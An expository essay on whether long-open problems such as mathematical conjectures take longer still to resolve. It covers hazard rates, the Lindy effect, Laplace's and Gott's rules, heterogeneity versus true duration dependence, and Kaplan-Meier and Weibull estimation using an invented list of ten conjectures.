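# Does a problem open for longer take longer still? Empirical tests of elapsed-time priors

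## What does it mean for a waiting time to depend on the time already waited?

An elapsed-time prior is a probability distribution for when something will happen, based only on how long it has gone without happening. ("Prior" is the Bayesian word for the probabilities a person starts with before looking at more specific evidence.) Forecasters use such priors when they have little other evidence, for instance to estimate how long the world will go without a nuclear war, or when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. On the Lindy view, the remaining wait tends to be longer the longer the wait has already lasted. The competing constant-hazard view is that the time already waited makes no difference.

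Unsolved mathematical conjectures make a convenient test because each has a date when it was stated and, if it is ever resolved, a date when it was proved or refuted. Suppose that one open conjecture is 10 years old and another is 300. Most people would probably say the younger one is more likely to be resolved in the next 50 years, because the older one must be hard if many generations of mathematicians have failed to resolve it. But a mathematician today would bring the same tools to both, and one could argue that failures with the tools of 1750 are poor evidence about whether today's tools will work. A problem might even become easier with time, if each failed attempt leaves partial results for the next. The yearly chance of a solution could therefore fall with age, stay level or rise, and we need a way to write these possibilities down.

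### Survival functions and hazard rates

The vocabulary comes from the study of lifespans, with "solved" in place of "dead". The survival function, S(t), is the share of problems still unsolved t years after someone posed them. It starts at 1 and can only go down. The hazard rate, h(t), or solution rate, is the chance per year that someone solves a problem, given that it is still open. If 400 of 1,000 conjectures are still open after 50 years, and mathematicians settle 8 of them in the following year, the hazard rate at age 50 is 8 in 400, or 2%. It is not 8 in 1,000, or 0.8%, because the 600 conjectures already settled are no longer counted.

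Either function determines the other. The hazard rate is the speed at which the survival curve drops, divided by its present height: h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t). That is also the slope of −ln S(t), so adding up the hazard from age 0 to age t gives −ln S(t), and therefore

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

Survival, the fraction of problems still open, is e⁻ᴴ, where H is the accumulated hazard. At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, H reaches 1 after a century, so e⁻¹, or about 37%, of the problems are still open. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* (2018) recommends the hazard rate because it often gives a clearer picture of mortality, but notes that any model of lifespans can also be stated in terms of survival.

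Now let the hazard rate be a constant, k. The formula becomes S(t) = e^(−kt), the exponential distribution. For a problem that has already stayed open for T years, the chance that it stays open for another t is the ratio of two heights of the curve:

S(T+t)/S(T) = e^(−k(T+t))/e^(−kT) = e^(−kt).

When the hazard rate is constant, the distribution of the remaining wait does not depend on T, the time already waited. Statisticians call the exponential distribution memoryless for this reason. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the median remaining wait is 69 years and the mean is 100 years, whether a conjecture was stated last week or in the seventeenth century. Radioactive atoms behave this way and naked mole rats nearly do, but most animals do not. Only the exponential has a constant hazard rate, so *Gini-Type Index for Ageing/Rejuvenating Populations* (2014) treats it as the border between "ageing"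 populations, whose death rate rises with age, and "rejuvenating" ones, whose death rate falls.

### The broad and the narrow Lindy effect

In 1982 the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot turned an anecdote about comedians' careers into "Lindy's Law", named after the delicatessen where the anecdote takes place. The essayist Nassim Taleb later popularized it with the example that a book in print for forty years can expect to stay in print for another forty. A conjecture's "life" is the time it stays open, so the same pattern means that the longer a problem has been open, the longer it should remain open. Cook's *The longer it has taken, the longer it will take* applies the idea to late projects in the same way, but adds that somebody who knows which pieces of the work are finished should use that knowledge instead.

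People use the term "Lindy effect" in different senses, as Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect*. In the broad sense, the remaining wait grows with age, and a hazard rate that falls with age is enough to produce this. The narrow sense is a far stronger claim, that the remaining wait is proportional to age and usually equal to it. For example, the survival curve S(t) = exp(−√t) has a steadily falling hazard rate. It belongs to the Weibull family, which Hall and Wellner include among their examples in *Estimation of Mean Residual Life*. The mean remaining wait at age T is 2(1+√T), which is 22 years at age 100 and 42 years at age 400. This is a Lindy effect only in the broad sense, because the wait less than doubles when the age quadruples.

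The narrow effect leaves room for only one family of curves. The mean remaining wait at age T is the area under the survival curve beyond T, divided by S(T). Suppose it always equals some multiple a of the age. Then

∫_T^∞ S(u) du = aT·S(T),

and differentiating both sides with respect to T gives −S = aS + aT·S′. Rearranged, this is −S′/S = (1 + 1/a)/T. The left-hand side is the hazard rate, so a proportional wait requires a hazard rate inversely proportional to age: h(T) = α/T, with α = 1 + 1/a. Accumulating that hazard gives a survival function that falls as a power of age, S(T) ∝ T^(−α), which is the Pareto distribution. Eliazar (2017), in *Lindy's Law*, worked out the connection, and Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, give a short proof along these lines, for use on signals from alien civilisations. There is a catch at the young end. A rate of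 α/T grows without limit as T approaches zero, so the curve needs a starting age, and the narrow effect cannot hold from the day somebody states a problem.

"Equal to its age" is still ambiguous, because the remaining wait could be a mean or a median. If the mean remaining wait equals the age, then a = 1 and α = 2. If the median does, half of the problems open at age T must still be open at age 2T, whatever T is, and a power law satisfies that only with α = 1. With α = 2, a problem that is 100 years old has a 1 − (100/150)², or 56%, chance of being solved in the next 50 years, and its median remaining wait is 41 years. With α = 1, the chance is 33% and the median wait is 100 years, while the mean wait is infinite because the survival curve falls too slowly for the area under it to be finite. No distribution can satisfy both definitions, and Ord concludes that anyone who believes in a narrow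 Lindy effect has to say which one they mean. The two classical arguments for forecasting from elapsed time, Laplace's and Gott's, both lead to the median version. "Lindy estimate" will therefore mean the guess that the median remaining wait equals the time already waited.

A theorem in *The Median Residual Lifetime* identified one form of the Pareto distribution as the only distribution whose median remaining wait rises linearly with age. Arnold and Brockett (1983) corrected this in *When Does the βth Percentile Residual Life Function Determine the Distribution?* Knowing one percentile of the remaining wait at every age does not determine the distribution unless something is also known about its tail. For example, if survival halves whenever age doubles, its value at age 10 fixes its values at 20, 40 and 80, but the curve can take many shapes between 10 and 20, provided it repeats them,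 suitably scaled, between 20 and 40. If half the problems open at any given age are still open at twice that age, the data would therefore fit the Lindy estimate but would not establish a power law.

### Laplace's rule and the unit of time

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule gives the chance that the next trial will succeed after n trials have all failed. Laplace supposed that every trial has the same unknown chance p of success, and that before any trials all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is then the average of (1−p)ⁿ over all values of p, which is 1/(n+1), and the chance of n+1 failures in a row is 1/(n+2). Dividing the second number by the first gives (n+1)/(n+2) as the chance that the next trial also fails, so the chance that it succeeds is 1/(n+2). Similarly, dividing 1/(n+m+1) by 1/(n+1) gives (n+1)/(n+m+1) as the chance that the next m trials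 all fail. Laplace illustrated the rule with the sunrise. He took recorded history to cover 1,826,213 days and put the odds that the sun would rise again tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) relates that he has been much ridiculed for this calculation.

Unlike sunrises, which come once a day, attempts on a conjecture have no natural unit, and the forecast depends on the unit chosen. For the 10-year-old conjecture and the next 50 years, a forecaster who counts in decades has one failed trial behind and five ahead. The chance of no solution is 2/7, so the chance of a solution is 71%. Counting in years makes the chance of no solution 11/61, so the chance of a solution is 82%. Counting in days raises it to 83%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, attribute this difference to the starting assumption. Before seeing any evidence,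 someone who counts in decades assumes a 1/2 chance that the first decade passes without a success. For someone who counts in years, the same assumption about p makes that chance 1/11.

One way out is to let the unit shrink to nothing. Cut each year into k pieces, so that T years without a solution are kT failed trials and the next t years are kt trials more. The chance that all of the new trials fail is (kT+1)/(kT+kt+1). As k grows, the ones cease to matter and the expression approaches T/(T+t). This is the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule: after T years without a solution, the chance of no solution in the next t years is

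1/(1 + t/T).

If waiting times follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1, the chance that a problem open for T years will be solved within the next t years depends only on the ratio of t to T. The chance is one half when t equals T, which is the Lindy estimate, and the solution rate at age T is 1/T a year.

The derivation gives a falling rate even though the chance of success, p, never changes. Each further failure is evidence that p was low all along, so the forecaster lowers their estimate of it. A collection of easy and hard problems, each with its own constant rate, would show the same decline.

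Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula in effect includes one success that nobody has observed, and that it gives poor guidance when T is much shorter than t. It would give a conjecture stated a year ago a 98% chance of being resolved within 50 years, and one stated this morning would be almost certain to be. Laplace's original rule has a milder form of the same fault. Tom Davidson, whose report on AGI timelines uses a modified version of the rule, objects in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* that the original gives every unprecedented event a 50% chance of happening in the first period, whether the event is a nuclear war or the collapse of a new skyscraper.

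### Gott's argument

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula without any trials in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He assumed that the moment at which somebody observes a thing is not special, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the thing's total duration. The chance that it falls in the first third, which would leave a future at least twice as long as the past, is therefore 1/3. In general, the chance that the future will last at least Y times as long as the past is 1/(1+Y), which is the time-invariant rule with Y = t/T. Gott preferred to give ranges, and argued that with 95% probability the future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. For a conjecture that is 300 years old, that range is about 8 to 11,700 more years.

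The agreement with Laplace is weaker independent confirmation than it seems. In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) accepts that Gott's statement is true of something picked at random from everything now in progress, provided its age is unknown to the person picking. Once the age is known, the chance of lasting another t years is S(T+t)/S(T), as it was for the constant hazard, which depends entirely on the survival curve. This equals Gott's figure at every age only if S is proportional to 1/T, meaning that the phenomenon has no characteristic time scale. Dogs do have one, and in 1999 Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs over ten years old, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, saying that his rule applied to a random dog from the full list of 24. All six dogs had died by the middle of 2008,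 so none reached twice its age.

This objection affects how to test the Lindy view. Suppose that mathematicians pose new problems at a steady pace and that every problem has a constant hazard rate. Of the problems open on any given date, about half will stay open for longer than they already have, because a random moment is as likely to fall in the first half of a problem's open life as in the second. Ord shows that the same holds for human lives, where the Lindy effect plainly fails. If we guess, in every year of a person's life, that they have as long left to live as they have already lived, half of the guesses will be too low and half too high. The guesses will be far too low for children and far too high for the old. A study that pooled problems of all ages and found that half stayed open for longer than they already had would therefore have learned nothing about hazard rates, so a useful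 test has to compare problems of different ages.

Caves still calls Gott's rule the best bet where nobody can identify a time scale. In baseball, another of his examples, a time scale for the wait is easy to find. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had gone 79 years without winning the World Series, and Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of a title by 2005. If all 30 clubs have an equal chance each year, the figure is 26%. The White Sox won in 2005, but one win by one team is only mild evidence for the constant rate. Neither Laplace's derivation nor Gott's can show whether conjectures are more like baseball titles or more like things without a time scale.

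### The two views at ages 10, 100 and 300

To answer the opening question, the table gives the chance of a solution in the next 50 years under the time-invariant rule, the mean version of the narrow Lindy effect, and a constant hazard of 1% a year (an illustrative figure).

| Age of the problem | Time-invariant rule (α = 1) | Mean version (α = 2) | Constant 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 83% | 97% | 39% |
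| 100 years | 33% | 56% | 39% |
| 300 years | 14% | 27% | 39% |

The time-invariant rule makes the young conjecture nearly six times as likely to be solved as the old one, while a constant hazard makes them equally likely. But for a conjecture about 100 years old, the two models give similar chances of a solution in the next half-century, 33% under the rule and 39% under the constant hazard, and at age 77 they coincide. They nearly agree at age 100 because the rule implies a solution rate of 1/T, which starts at 1% a year, the same as the constant hazard, and falls only to 0.67% over the following 50 years.

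So problems of middling age are nearly useless for telling the two forecasts apart, and most of the evidence comes from very young and very old ones. By a rough calculation, if the constant rate were known beforehand to be 1% a year, a study would need some 500 problems aged 100, followed for 50 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. About 25 problems aged 300 would be enough, as would fewer than ten aged 10. A higher constant rate lowers the age at which the two forecasts meet (at 2% a year it is about 29). In practice nobody knows the rate beforehand, which makes a spread of ages even more important, because if all the problems are the same age, some constant rate will always match the Lindy forecast perfectly.

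The forecast for young problems needs some care, because predicting 50 years ahead from 10 years of waiting is close to the case that Sevilla and Erdil warn about. If the 83% turned out much too high, the rule might be wrong only for young problems, with a true Lindy pattern setting in later. To correct for this, Davidson replaces 1/(n+2) with 1/(n+M+2), choosing M so that the chance in the first year is reasonable. This amounts to crediting every problem with M extra years of failure. With M = 100, the chances of a solution in the next 50 years become 31% at age 10 and 11% at age 300. The solution rate still falls with age, but the young conjecture's advantage shrinks from nearly six to one to less than three to one, so a test would need more problems to detect it.

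## Can one problem's falling chances be told apart from a mix of easy and hard problems?

The solution rate for a pool of conjectures can fall as they age even if the rate for each one stays the same. A study that finds a falling rate across many conjectures therefore does not show that the typical conjecture becomes harder to settle over the years, say because mathematicians lose interest in it.

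In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 equally old conjectures, half are easy, with a constant solution rate of 5% a year, and half are hard, with a constant rate of 0.5%. At the start the pooled rate is the average, 2.75% a year. After 50 years only 41 of the easy ones are still open, against 389 of the hard ones, so the pooled rate is (41 × 5% + 389 × 0.5%)/430, or 0.93%. After 100 years 3 easy and 303 hard ones remain, and the rate is 0.55%. By then the median remaining wait has grown from 36 years to 136. The pool therefore shows a Lindy effect in the broad sense, although every problem in it has a constant solution rate.

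At any age, the pooled rate is the average of the individual rates over the problems still open, and the problems with high rates tend to leave first. If the individual rates are constant, the speed of the decline equals the variance of the rates among the open problems:

h′(t) = −Var(k | still open at t).

In the example, each rate starts 2.25 percentage points from the average, so the variance is 0.0225², or about 0.0005, and the pooled rate starts out falling by 0.05 percentage points a year. Since a variance cannot be negative, the pooled rate can never rise if each problem's rate is constant, and it stays level only if all the open problems are equally hard. Engineers have known this since at least 1963, when Frank Proschan gave what became the standard example, in which a mixture of exponential lifetimes has a falling failure rate.

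### How closely a mixture can imitate the Lindy effect

Once the easy problems have gone, the two-type pool has a constant rate of 0.5%, and the Lindy effect disappears. For the decline to continue, Ord notes, the pool must contain rates arbitrarily close to zero. The gamma distribution allows this and keeps the mathematics simple. Let the share of problems with rate k be proportional to k^(a−1)e^(−bk), which makes the average rate a/b. Averaging the survival curves e^(−kt) over all the rates gives

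S(t) = (b/(b+t))^a and h(t) = a/(b+t).

A problem with rate k is still open at age t with probability e^(−kt). Multiplying the factor e^(−bk) in the gamma density by this probability gives e^(−(b+t)k), so the rates of the problems still open also follow a gamma distribution, with b+t in place of b. Their average is a/(b+t), which is h(t).

When a = 1, the median remaining wait at age T is T + b, or the Lindy estimate plus a constant b years. Davidson's correction to Laplace's rule, which adds M years of failure to every problem's record, gives the same forecasts as this mixture with b = M + 1. The table compares the two-type pool with a gamma pool that has the same starting rate (a = 1, b = 36.4).

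| Age | Two types: yearly rate | Two types: median remaining wait | Gamma: yearly rate | Gamma: median remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2.75% | 36 years | 2.75% | 36 years |
| 50 years | 0.93% | 119 years | 1.16% | 86 years |
| 100 years | 0.55% | 136 years | 0.73% | 136 years |
| 300 years | 0.50% | 139 years | 0.30% | 336 years |

The median waits agree for new problems and for century-old ones, but differ by a factor of more than two for problems open for 300 years. Whether a Lindy effect lasts depends on the hardest problems in the pool, which have produced the fewest solutions to learn from. There is some reason to expect their rates to roughly follow a gamma distribution. In *Duration Models*, a survey of the statistics of waiting times, Van den Berg (2000) reports that if rates vary continuously down to zero, then under mild conditions the rates of long survivors approach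 a gamma distribution, whatever their initial distribution.

Ord assumes the rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and the pooled rate then approaches 1/t, as in the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule. He then lets each problem's rate rise with age, as k·t^β, with k also spread evenly. The pooled rate still falls, and approaches (β+1)/t. With β = 1, every problem's yearly chance doubles when its age doubles, yet the pooled rate approaches 2/t, which makes the mean remaining wait equal to the age. So a list of conjectures could follow the mean version of the narrow Lindy effect even if every conjecture on it were getting easier.

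A mix of easy and hard problems stops making the remaining wait grow with age when each problem's solution rate rises exponentially. If each rate grows by 2% a year, perhaps because research effort does, the pooled rate for the problems still open levels off at about 2% a year, and the remaining wait stops growing. Ord suggests that this may be why human lifespans show no Lindy effect, since death rates rise exponentially in later life.

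### What it takes to separate the two causes

The survival curve exp(−√t), used earlier as an example of a broad Lindy effect, could arise if every problem had the same falling rate. But Van den Berg shows that a mixture of constant rates can also produce it, if the rates follow a positive stable distribution, which has so many very high values that its mean is infinite. If each problem's rate instead rises in proportion to its age, the same distribution of difficulty gives a constant pooled rate.

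Solution times alone therefore cannot show whether a falling solution rate reflects each problem's declining chances or a mix of easy and hard problems. Labour economists have the same difficulty explaining why people who have been unemployed longer are less likely to find a job. *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity* (2023) points out that this pattern could arise from differences between workers whose individual chances stay constant, or from declining chances among identical workers. If the pooled rate rises with age, however, at least some individual rates must be rising, because mixing can only make the pooled rate fall faster, or rise more slowly, than the individual rates do.

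Separating the two causes requires extra data. Elbers and Ridder (1982) proved in *True and Spurious Duration Dependence* that it can be done if the solution rate also depends on something observable, such as a problem's field. Suppose that problems in one field of mathematics have twice the solution rate of equally difficult problems in another. If all problems within a field are alike and their rates fall with age, the observed ratio between the fields stays at two to one. If each field instead mixes easy and hard problems, the ratio changes over time. For example, let the slower field be the two-type pool above and the faster field have rates of 10% and 1%. The faster field runs out of easy problems sooner, so the ratio drops to about 1.1 after 35 years. It recovers to 1.8 after a century, when the slower field has run out of easy problems too.

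The proof makes the strong assumptions that the observable feature multiplies the rate by the same factor at every age, that it is unrelated to hidden difficulty, and that the average of the hidden rates is finite. *The Identifiability of the Proportional Hazard Model* (Heckman and Singer, 1984) replaces the finite average with an assumption about how common very high rates are. According to Van den Berg, neither assumption can be tested, because for any model with a finite average there is another with an infinite average that fits the data exactly as well. The estimates are also imprecise. For one leading method, the error in the estimated mix of difficulties is inversely proportional to the square of the logarithm of the sample size. Going from 100 problems to 10,000 would cut that error to about a quarter, whereas the error of an ordinary average would fall to a tenth.

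This method works poorly for conjectures because their most visible features, such as fame or a prize, are related to their difficulty. People offer prizes for problems they already believe to be hard.

A second waiting time for the same problem would help far more. If the share of waits longer than t is again exp(−√t), 37% of waits last longer than one time unit. If every problem has the same falling rate, two waits for the same problem are independent, and both last longer than one time unit in 14% of cases (0.37 × 0.37). If the curve comes from a mixture of constant rates, both do in 24% of cases, because a problem that took long the first time is probably a hard one. Van den Berg reports that two waits for each subject studied are enough to identify the model without observable features or any assumption about very high rates, although hidden difficulty must still multiply the rate by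 the same factor at every age.

But a conjecture is solved only once. Observing a second wait would require another community of mathematicians working on it in isolation from the first. Researchers could instead compare pairs of equally hard conjectures, much as medical researchers compare twins, but they would need to know in advance which conjectures were equally hard. Even then, the second wait would add little information if many of the problems were still open.

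When a final success happens only once, researchers can sometimes use an intermediate event that repeats to tell falling individual chances from a mix of easy and hard cases. Cederlöf and Roman (2025), in *Duration Dependence and Job Search over the Spell*, did this with 2.4 million monthly reports from Swedish job seekers, who can attend many interviews before they find work. Among those still unemployed, the share with an interview in a given month fell from 21% in month 2 to 12% in month 12, or about 6% a month. When Cederlöf and Roman compared each person only with themselves earlier in the search, the decline was less than 1% a month. They attribute 10–14% of the overall decline to the time spent unemployed, and the rest to the more employable people leaving first. For conjectures, the nearest equivalent of an interview would be a partial result. Applying the method would require the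 publication date of each partial result and some agreement on what counts as one.

AI agents can repeat a task, and the extra data have challenged the idea that their chance of failure stays constant as they work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explained why agents succeed less often on longer tasks by assuming a constant chance of failure for each minute that a human would need. The analyst Gus Hamilton then fitted Weibull curves, whose shape parameter is 1 if that chance is constant and lower if it falls, and found values of around 0.6 for most AI models. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this as evidence that the chance of failure falls during a task.

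Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such a curve cannot support the conclusion. The same fit gave a shape of 0.53 on data that Zhao simulated with constant hazards and tasks of mixed difficulty. Real tasks do differ in difficulty. Zhao cites a finding that when an agent repeated a task from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, its runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. About 60% would be expected if the runs were independent. An anonymous submission that Zhao also cites used the repeated runs to correct for difficulty and found shapes above 1, which would mean that the chance of failure rises during a task.

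The correction assumes that a short task is as hard as the opening of a long one. Zhao tested this on a chain of calculations. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. If the same is true of METR's tasks, the corrected shapes are too high. So even with repeated runs, it is uncertain whether an individual task's hazard rises or falls.

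### When the cause matters to a forecaster

The cause of the decline doesn't matter for some forecasts. If a forecaster knows only that a problem comes from the two-type pool and has been open for 100 years, the chance of a solution in the next 50 years is 1 − S(150)/S(100), or 23%. The chance would also be 23% if all the problems were alike and each one's rate followed the pooled curve.

The reason older problems are less likely to be solved matters once the forecaster knows more than a problem's age. Suppose an expert can reliably recognise a hard problem. In the mixture, a problem known to be hard has a 0.5% chance of being solved each year, whether it is 10 or 200 years old, so its age adds no information. If each problem's chances fall over time instead, age still matters after the expert has given an opinion.

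The distinction also matters when applying a result to a different list. A list of only hard problems would have a rate of 0.5% from the first day, so a forecaster who used the falling curve from the mixed pool would expect far too many early solutions. Someone who wants to revive work on old problems would also need to know whether the rate is low because mathematicians moved on to other problems, which new funding might reverse, or because the old problems were always hard.

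### Lindy effects in the data and in the forecaster's mind

The formula a/(b+t) applies to a mix of actual problems, but also to a single problem with an unknown constant rate, if a gamma distribution describes the forecaster's uncertainty about that rate. Ord's example is a radioactive atom of an unknown isotope. The longer the atom goes without decaying, the lower the estimated decay rate, as in Laplace's derivation, but the actual rate stays constant.

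Ord therefore distinguishes an empirical Lindy effect, which appears in the observed distribution of waiting times, from an epistemic one, which appears in a rational forecaster's estimates. Data can refute the empirical effect for a given class of things, but can't really refute the epistemic effect, because it follows from the forecaster's assumptions and evidence. The useful question is which assumptions and evidence produce it.

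The epistemic effect, a decline that comes only from uncertainty about the rate, shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose all conjectures share one constant rate, and a forecaster starts with the gamma distribution from the table (a = 1, b = 36.4). If their only evidence is one conjecture that stays open for 100 years, their estimate of the rate falls from 2.75% to 0.73%. Suppose instead that they have already seen mathematicians solve 100 conjectures in a combined 10,000 years of waiting. Each solution adds one to a and each year of waiting adds one to b, so their estimate is 101/10,036, or 1.01%. Another conjecture that stays open for 100 years lowers it only to 1.00%, so the effect has almost vanished. If the conjectures really differed in difficulty, the decline would remain, and more data would make the estimate of it more precise. A forecaster can thus have good reason to use a Lindy-like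 prior for an unprecedented event, even if solved problems turn out to show no Lindy effect.

### Why Gott's successful predictions are not evidence

On 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared in *Nature*, Gott tested his rule on the 44 plays and musicals then running on and off Broadway. Ord reports that 42 of them had closed by 2016, all within their 95% ranges (1/39 to 39 times the run so far). Gott also checked the 313 world leaders in power on the same date, and 94% stayed within their ranges, close to the predicted 95%. Because a few were still in office, Gott (2007) based this figure on the assumption that none of them would serve past the age of 100.

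The rule's ranges are very wide. Gott mentions two of the shows in a *New Scientist* article. *The Will Rogers Follies* had been open for 757 days and closed after another 101, while *Kiss of the Spider Woman* had been open for 24 days and lasted another 765. Both count as successes for the rule, even though the older show closed much sooner, the reverse of what the Lindy effect would suggest. These two shows illustrate how easy the test is to pass, though they prove nothing about the other 42.

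A more serious problem is that the rule would have passed however the shows' durations were distributed, for the same reason that Lindy estimates are too low as often as they are too high, even for human lives. Ord proves the result about Lindy estimates by drawing each life as a horizontal bar and making one estimate for every year along it. The estimates in the first half of a bar are too low and those in the second half too high, so each bar contributes equally many of both, whatever its length. If each bar instead represents a show's run, Gott's range fails only in the first and last 2.5% of the bar, so it must be right 95% of the time. Testing the rule on the shows running on a single date gives roughly the same result, provided that new shows open at a steady pace.

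Ord calls such an estimate well calibrated, but it can still be inaccurate. If every problem has a constant 1% chance of being solved each year, and new problems are added at a steady pace, the Lindy estimate misses the true remaining wait by 100 years on average. Guessing 69 years for every problem, whatever its age, misses by only 69 years on average. Both guesses are too low half the time, so you can't tell that the fixed guess is more accurate by checking only how often each is too low.

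A proper test requires looking at each age separately. The next table gives the share of open problems that each model predicts will still be open at twice their present age.

| Age now | Narrow Lindy effect (median) | Constant 1% a year | Two-type mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% still open at 20 | 90% | 82% |
| 100 years | 50% still open at 200 | 37% | 60% |
| 300 years | 50% still open at 600 | 5% | 22% |

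Data like those in the last column would count against the narrow effect, even though that pool has the broad one. To detect the broad effect, a study has to estimate the solution rate at each age and check whether it falls, which is harder when the list of problems is incomplete. Gott's 95% ranges would be a poor test for either effect, even with the problems sorted by age, because under a constant 1% rate they would still be right for 98% of problems aged 10, 97% of those aged 100 and 93% of those aged 300.

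## How is a solution rate estimated from a list of problems?

To find out whether the solution rate falls with age, a researcher needs a list of problems and the years they were posed and solved. A researcher can do the arithmetic by hand, but a good list is harder to get. The missing problems are rarely a random selection, and several of the most likely gaps would hide a Lindy effect.

### Fixing the two dates

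In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) advise medical researchers to define the event, the starting point and the risk set before they begin. For a conjecture, the event is a proof or a refutation, and the starting point is when the conjecture was first stated. The risk set at a given age contains every problem on the list that was still open at that age.

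Each definition has awkward cases. The mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems includes some that other people posed and Paul Erdős popularised, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a selection of the hardest problems on the site that are still open. A researcher who dated such a problem from Erdős's first mention of it would underestimate how long it had been open. Partial solutions are also hard to classify. Mathematicians have settled two of the three parts of problem 12, and only a variant of problem 138, and *FrontierMath Erdős* counts both as open. Another researcher might count problem 12 as three separate problems. Either rule is defensible if it applies to every problem, but a researcher who accepts partial solutions more readily for old problems than for new ones will overestimate the rate at which old problems are solved.

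A paper that seems to settle a problem may later turn out to contain an error, in which case the problem is open again, or to overlap with earlier work, in which case the earlier date may be the right one. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) warns that either could be true of solutions in its own count. Some dates also can't be found, and Hisano and Sornette (2012) had to drop 16 of about 160 conjectures from *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* for this reason.

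For an open problem, the researcher knows only that the wait for a solution is longer than the problem's present age. Statisticians call such a record censored. Censored records are still informative. For example, a conjecture from 1870 that remains open is evidence that some waits exceed 150 years.

### The Kaplan-Meier curve by hand

Here are ten invented conjectures, as they stand in 2026.

| Conjecture | Posed | Solved | Years open |
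|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1850 | 1862 | 12 |
| B | 1870 | still open | 156 |
| C | 1890 | 1985 | 95 |
| D | 1900 | 1930 | 30 |
| E | 1925 | 1995 | 70 |
| F | 1940 | still open | 86 |
| G | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| H | 1970 | 2015 | 45 |
| I | 1985 | still open | 41 |
| J | 2006 | still open | 20 |

To make a Kaplan-Meier estimate of the survival curve, the researcher takes each age at which a problem was solved, counts the problems still at risk, and works out what share of them stayed open. The curve at any age is the product of the shares up to that age. A problem that is still open stays at risk up to its present age and then drops out, without being counted as solved.

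| Age | At risk | Share staying open | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 12 | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 30 | 7 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 45 | 5 | 4/5 | 55% |
| 70 | 4 | 3/4 | 41% |
| 95 | 2 | 1/2 | 21% |

At age 30, for example, seven problems are at risk, because G and A had already been solved and J is only 20 years old. The curve drops below 50% at age 70, so the estimated median wait is 70 years. After age 95 the curve stays at 21%, because only B is left and it is still open.

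The six solved problems alone give a median of 37.5 years, and only one of them (17%) took longer than 70 years, compared with 41% on the Kaplan-Meier curve. Long waits are less likely to have ended by 2026, so they are scarce among solved problems. Treating all the open problems as solved in 2026 also gives too short a median, 43 years. Alligon and colleagues measured the error on 1,000 simulated waits with a true median of 25. The Kaplan-Meier estimate was 25.1, while discarding the censored waits gave 22.1.

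Leaving out the open problems also distorts how the estimated rate changes with age. A rough rate for an age band is the number of solutions in it divided by the total years that problems spent in it. Up to age 50, the ten conjectures were open for a total of 353 years and four were solved, a rate of 1.1% a year. After age 50, they were open for 207 years and two were solved, a rate of 1.0%. The rate is about level, but with the solved problems alone it appears to rise from 2.1% to 3.1%, because every problem on such a list was eventually solved. A study restricted to solved problems could therefore miss a real Lindy effect.

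Ten problems are enough to illustrate the arithmetic, but the estimates are very imprecise. The 41% estimate at age 70 has a standard error of 18 percentage points, and the curve beyond that age is based on only a few problems.

*Effect of right censoring bias on survival analysis* (2020) also lists assumptions behind the Kaplan-Meier estimate. Censoring must be unrelated to a case's prospects, which is plausible for conjectures if problems are censored only because the study ends in 2026. The recorded dates must be correct. Survival must also not depend on when a case entered the study. This last assumption is doubtful for conjectures, because problems posed in 1850 and 1990 may differ in difficulty, and mathematicians have worked on them with different tools.

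### Testing the shape

To test whether the rate falls, a researcher can fit a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale and k the shape. Its hazard rate is

h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1).

As before, the hazard is constant if k = 1, falls with age if k is below 1, and rises with age if k is above 1. At k = 0.75, the solution rate falls by 16% each time a problem's age doubles, and at k = 0.5 it falls by 29%.

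The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the k and λ that make the recorded waits most probable. A problem solved at age t contributes the density f(t) = h(t)S(t) to the likelihood, and one still open at age t contributes S(t). For the ten invented conjectures, this gives k = 1.0 with a standard error of about 0.34, so the data are compatible with anything from a steeply falling to a steeply rising rate. Fitting only the six solved problems gives k = 1.26.

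The estimate of k becomes more precise as the number of solved problems grows. *A revisit to maximum likelihood estimation of Weibull model parameters* (Truong, Mphekgwana and Pal, 2025) gives the large-sample variance of the estimated k as k²/(ζ(2)n), where n is the number of complete waits and ζ(2) = π²/6. The standard error is therefore 0.78k/√n, which is 0.10 at k = 1 with 60 solved problems and none open.

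That is still rather coarse. The true k would have to be about 0.75 or lower for an 80% chance of detecting a falling rate at the 5% significance level. Detecting k = 0.9, where the rate drops by 7% with each doubling of age, would take about 430 solved problems.

The formula slightly understates the spread of estimates from small samples. In simulations reported in *Minimum message length inference of the Weibull distribution* (Makalic and Schmidt, 2022), estimates from 50 complete waits at k = 1 had a standard deviation of about 0.12, compared with 0.11 from the formula. The estimate also tends to be too high, by about 1.38k/n according to Truong and colleagues. At k = 1, the excess is 0.02 with 60 waits and 0.14 with ten. This bias makes a falling rate harder to detect.

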